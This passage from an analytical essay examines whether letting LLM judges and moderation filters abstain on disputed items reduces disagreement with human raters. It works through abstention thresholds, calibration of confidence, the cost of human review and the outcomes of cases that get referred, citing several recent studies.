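The figures of 10 and 28 percent apply to a system that can identify exactly where people disagree. A real system will also abstain on some items that nobody disputes. The table shows how often it must then abstain to lower the floor in the same population, assuming it still picks the majority's answer every time it answers.

| Share of abstentions that are really disputed | Abstentions needed for 10% | Abstentions needed for 5% |
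|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% of all items | 28% of all items |
| 80% | 14% | 37% |
| 60% | 25% | 54% |
| 50% | 40% | 70% |

If the system abstained at random, 40 percent of the items it skipped would be disputed, and the floor would stay at 12 percent no matter how many it skipped.

The chat experiment by Jung and colleagues is somewhat encouraging, because the items that the judges declined were clearly more divisive than the ones they answered. The most popular answer received an average of 81.5 percent of the raters' votes on declined items, compared with 90.2 percent on answered items. But many of the declined items can't have been close to an even split, since panels of three to five raters tossing coins would have averaged only about 69 to 75 percent.

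Two studies had similar results. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), LLMs were less certain about questions on which three annotators had disagreed. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five raters were unanimous on only about a quarter of items. An LLM judge matched the winning yes/no label with a score of 0.80 when three or four raters agreed and 0.755 when only two did. The paper calls this a heavy correlation, but people's agreement with each other fell much further, from 0.69 to 0.47.

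A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its verdict is correct. Badshah and colleagues measured how often confidence was higher for a correct verdict than for an error, where 50 percent is chance. Stated confidence scored between 45 and 50 percent for their four judges on all three benchmarks, while confidence computed from the probabilities in both orders scored between 69 and 82 percent.

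Newer models have not solved this. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, asked GPT-5.6 Terra to predict how often each side of 500 weighted three-sided dice would come up, and varied how much it was told about the dice. With no description, its predictions were far off, but its average confidence was 91 out of 100. When told only that the dice were weighted, it was just as wrong, but its confidence fell to 0.4. With a detailed description, it was almost exactly right, but its confidence was only 15. On the sentence pairs of ChaosNLI, its confidence averaged above 90, though its predicted vote shares were about three times as far from the real ones as two halves of the human panel were from each other. Lail, who works for a company that sells evaluation tools, tested only one model with one prompt design, but the results are bad enough to rule out using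 stated confidence to detect disputed questions.

A threshold for abstaining requires only that the model rank cases correctly by how much people disagree about them. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) distinguishes whether a model's uncertainty rises with human disagreement from whether the model predicts the actual vote shares. A model that always understates disagreement can still rank cases correctly, and calibration will then put the threshold in the right place. The cheap moderation model that Yadav tested did not rank them correctly, since its uncertainty had almost no correlation with the raters' disagreement.

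### What happens to the unanswered cases

A judge that ranks summaries can skip a pair without much harm, but when a content filter abstains, the comment still has to be either visible or hidden while it waits for review. The delay harms the people the comment targets if it stays up, or its writer if it stays hidden. The company has to choose between these harms, and calibration provides no basis for the choice.

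Setting the threshold for abstaining involves a similar choice, because the optimal threshold depends on what an error is taken to cost. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) decide when a moderation system should call in a person by weighing the cost of a review against the cost of an error. Most of them work for the advertising technology company Zefr, and they estimate the cost of an error from the revenue lost when customers leave. By that estimate, a review costs about 0.64 times as much as an error, so if reviewers are always right, a review is worth its cost only when the system is more than 64 percent likely to be wrong. The paper's own formula halves that threshold to 32 percent, because it charges for every missed error and also credits every caught one. If counting the harm to the person abused made an error cost ten times as much as a review, the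 first calculation would put the threshold at 10 percent.

Referring disputed items doesn't remove the floor on disagreement either, because someone eventually judges them. If a system answers 72 of 100 items from the population above and refers the other 28, which are disputed, a random rater will disagree with 5 percent of its answers, or 3.6 on average. The total number of disagreements also depends on how the 28 referred items are decided.

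| How the 28 items end | Random rater disagrees on these | Random rater disagrees on all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Default that matches the majority | 30% | 12.0% |
| Default that opposes the majority | 70% | 23.2% |
| One randomly chosen reviewer decides | 42% | 15.4% |
| Majority of three randomly chosen reviewers | 39% | 14.4% |

The certified rate is 5 percent in every row, and it is accurate for the 72 answered items. But people affected by the filter are subject to all 100 outcomes, and across those, abstention has not improved on the original 12 percent. Reviewers drawn from the same public do slightly worse than a system that already identifies the majority's view, because one or three reviewers often happen to hold the minority view.

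Sometimes the next reviewer is another model, as in the cascade of three judges. That helps only if the models make different mistakes. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an experiment by Rao and Callison-Burch in which three low-priced LLM judges made nearly all of the same errors that JEV, a commercial judge, was most confident about. Selective evaluation also never refers confident errors to another reviewer.

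Referring cases to people works well when the reviewer knows something the system doesn't, such as the rest of the conversation. Lail therefore proposes sending experts the cases where the judge lacks information and keeping back those on which experts disagree. A 50/50 prediction can reflect either missing information or disagreement. To tell them apart, his method treats the judge's prediction as if it were a certain number of ratings and adds the real ones. If a prediction of 90 percent "harmful" is worth five ratings, and four of ten people have said "harmful", the estimate is (4.5 + 4)/15, or about 57 percent. One more rating would move it only slightly, so asking more people would reveal little about the item, however divided they are.

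On ChaosNLI, collecting new ratings for the items ranked highest by ignorance removed 83 percent more error in the predicted vote shares than collecting the same number for the items ranked highest by total uncertainty. Choosing the items with the fewest ratings did almost as well. Choosing items by ignorance improves a company's estimate of what people think, but items with a well-measured even split still need a verdict.

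Bachar and colleagues have the model report why it is unsure. Cases with missing or ambiguous evidence go to a senior reviewer, and cases the policy doesn't cover go to the people who write the guidelines. These routes suit missing knowledge and vague rules, but when raters have the whole conversation, understand the rule and still disagree about whether a joke is harmful, neither route addresses the cause. The senior reviewer can settle such a case only because the company gave her the authority.
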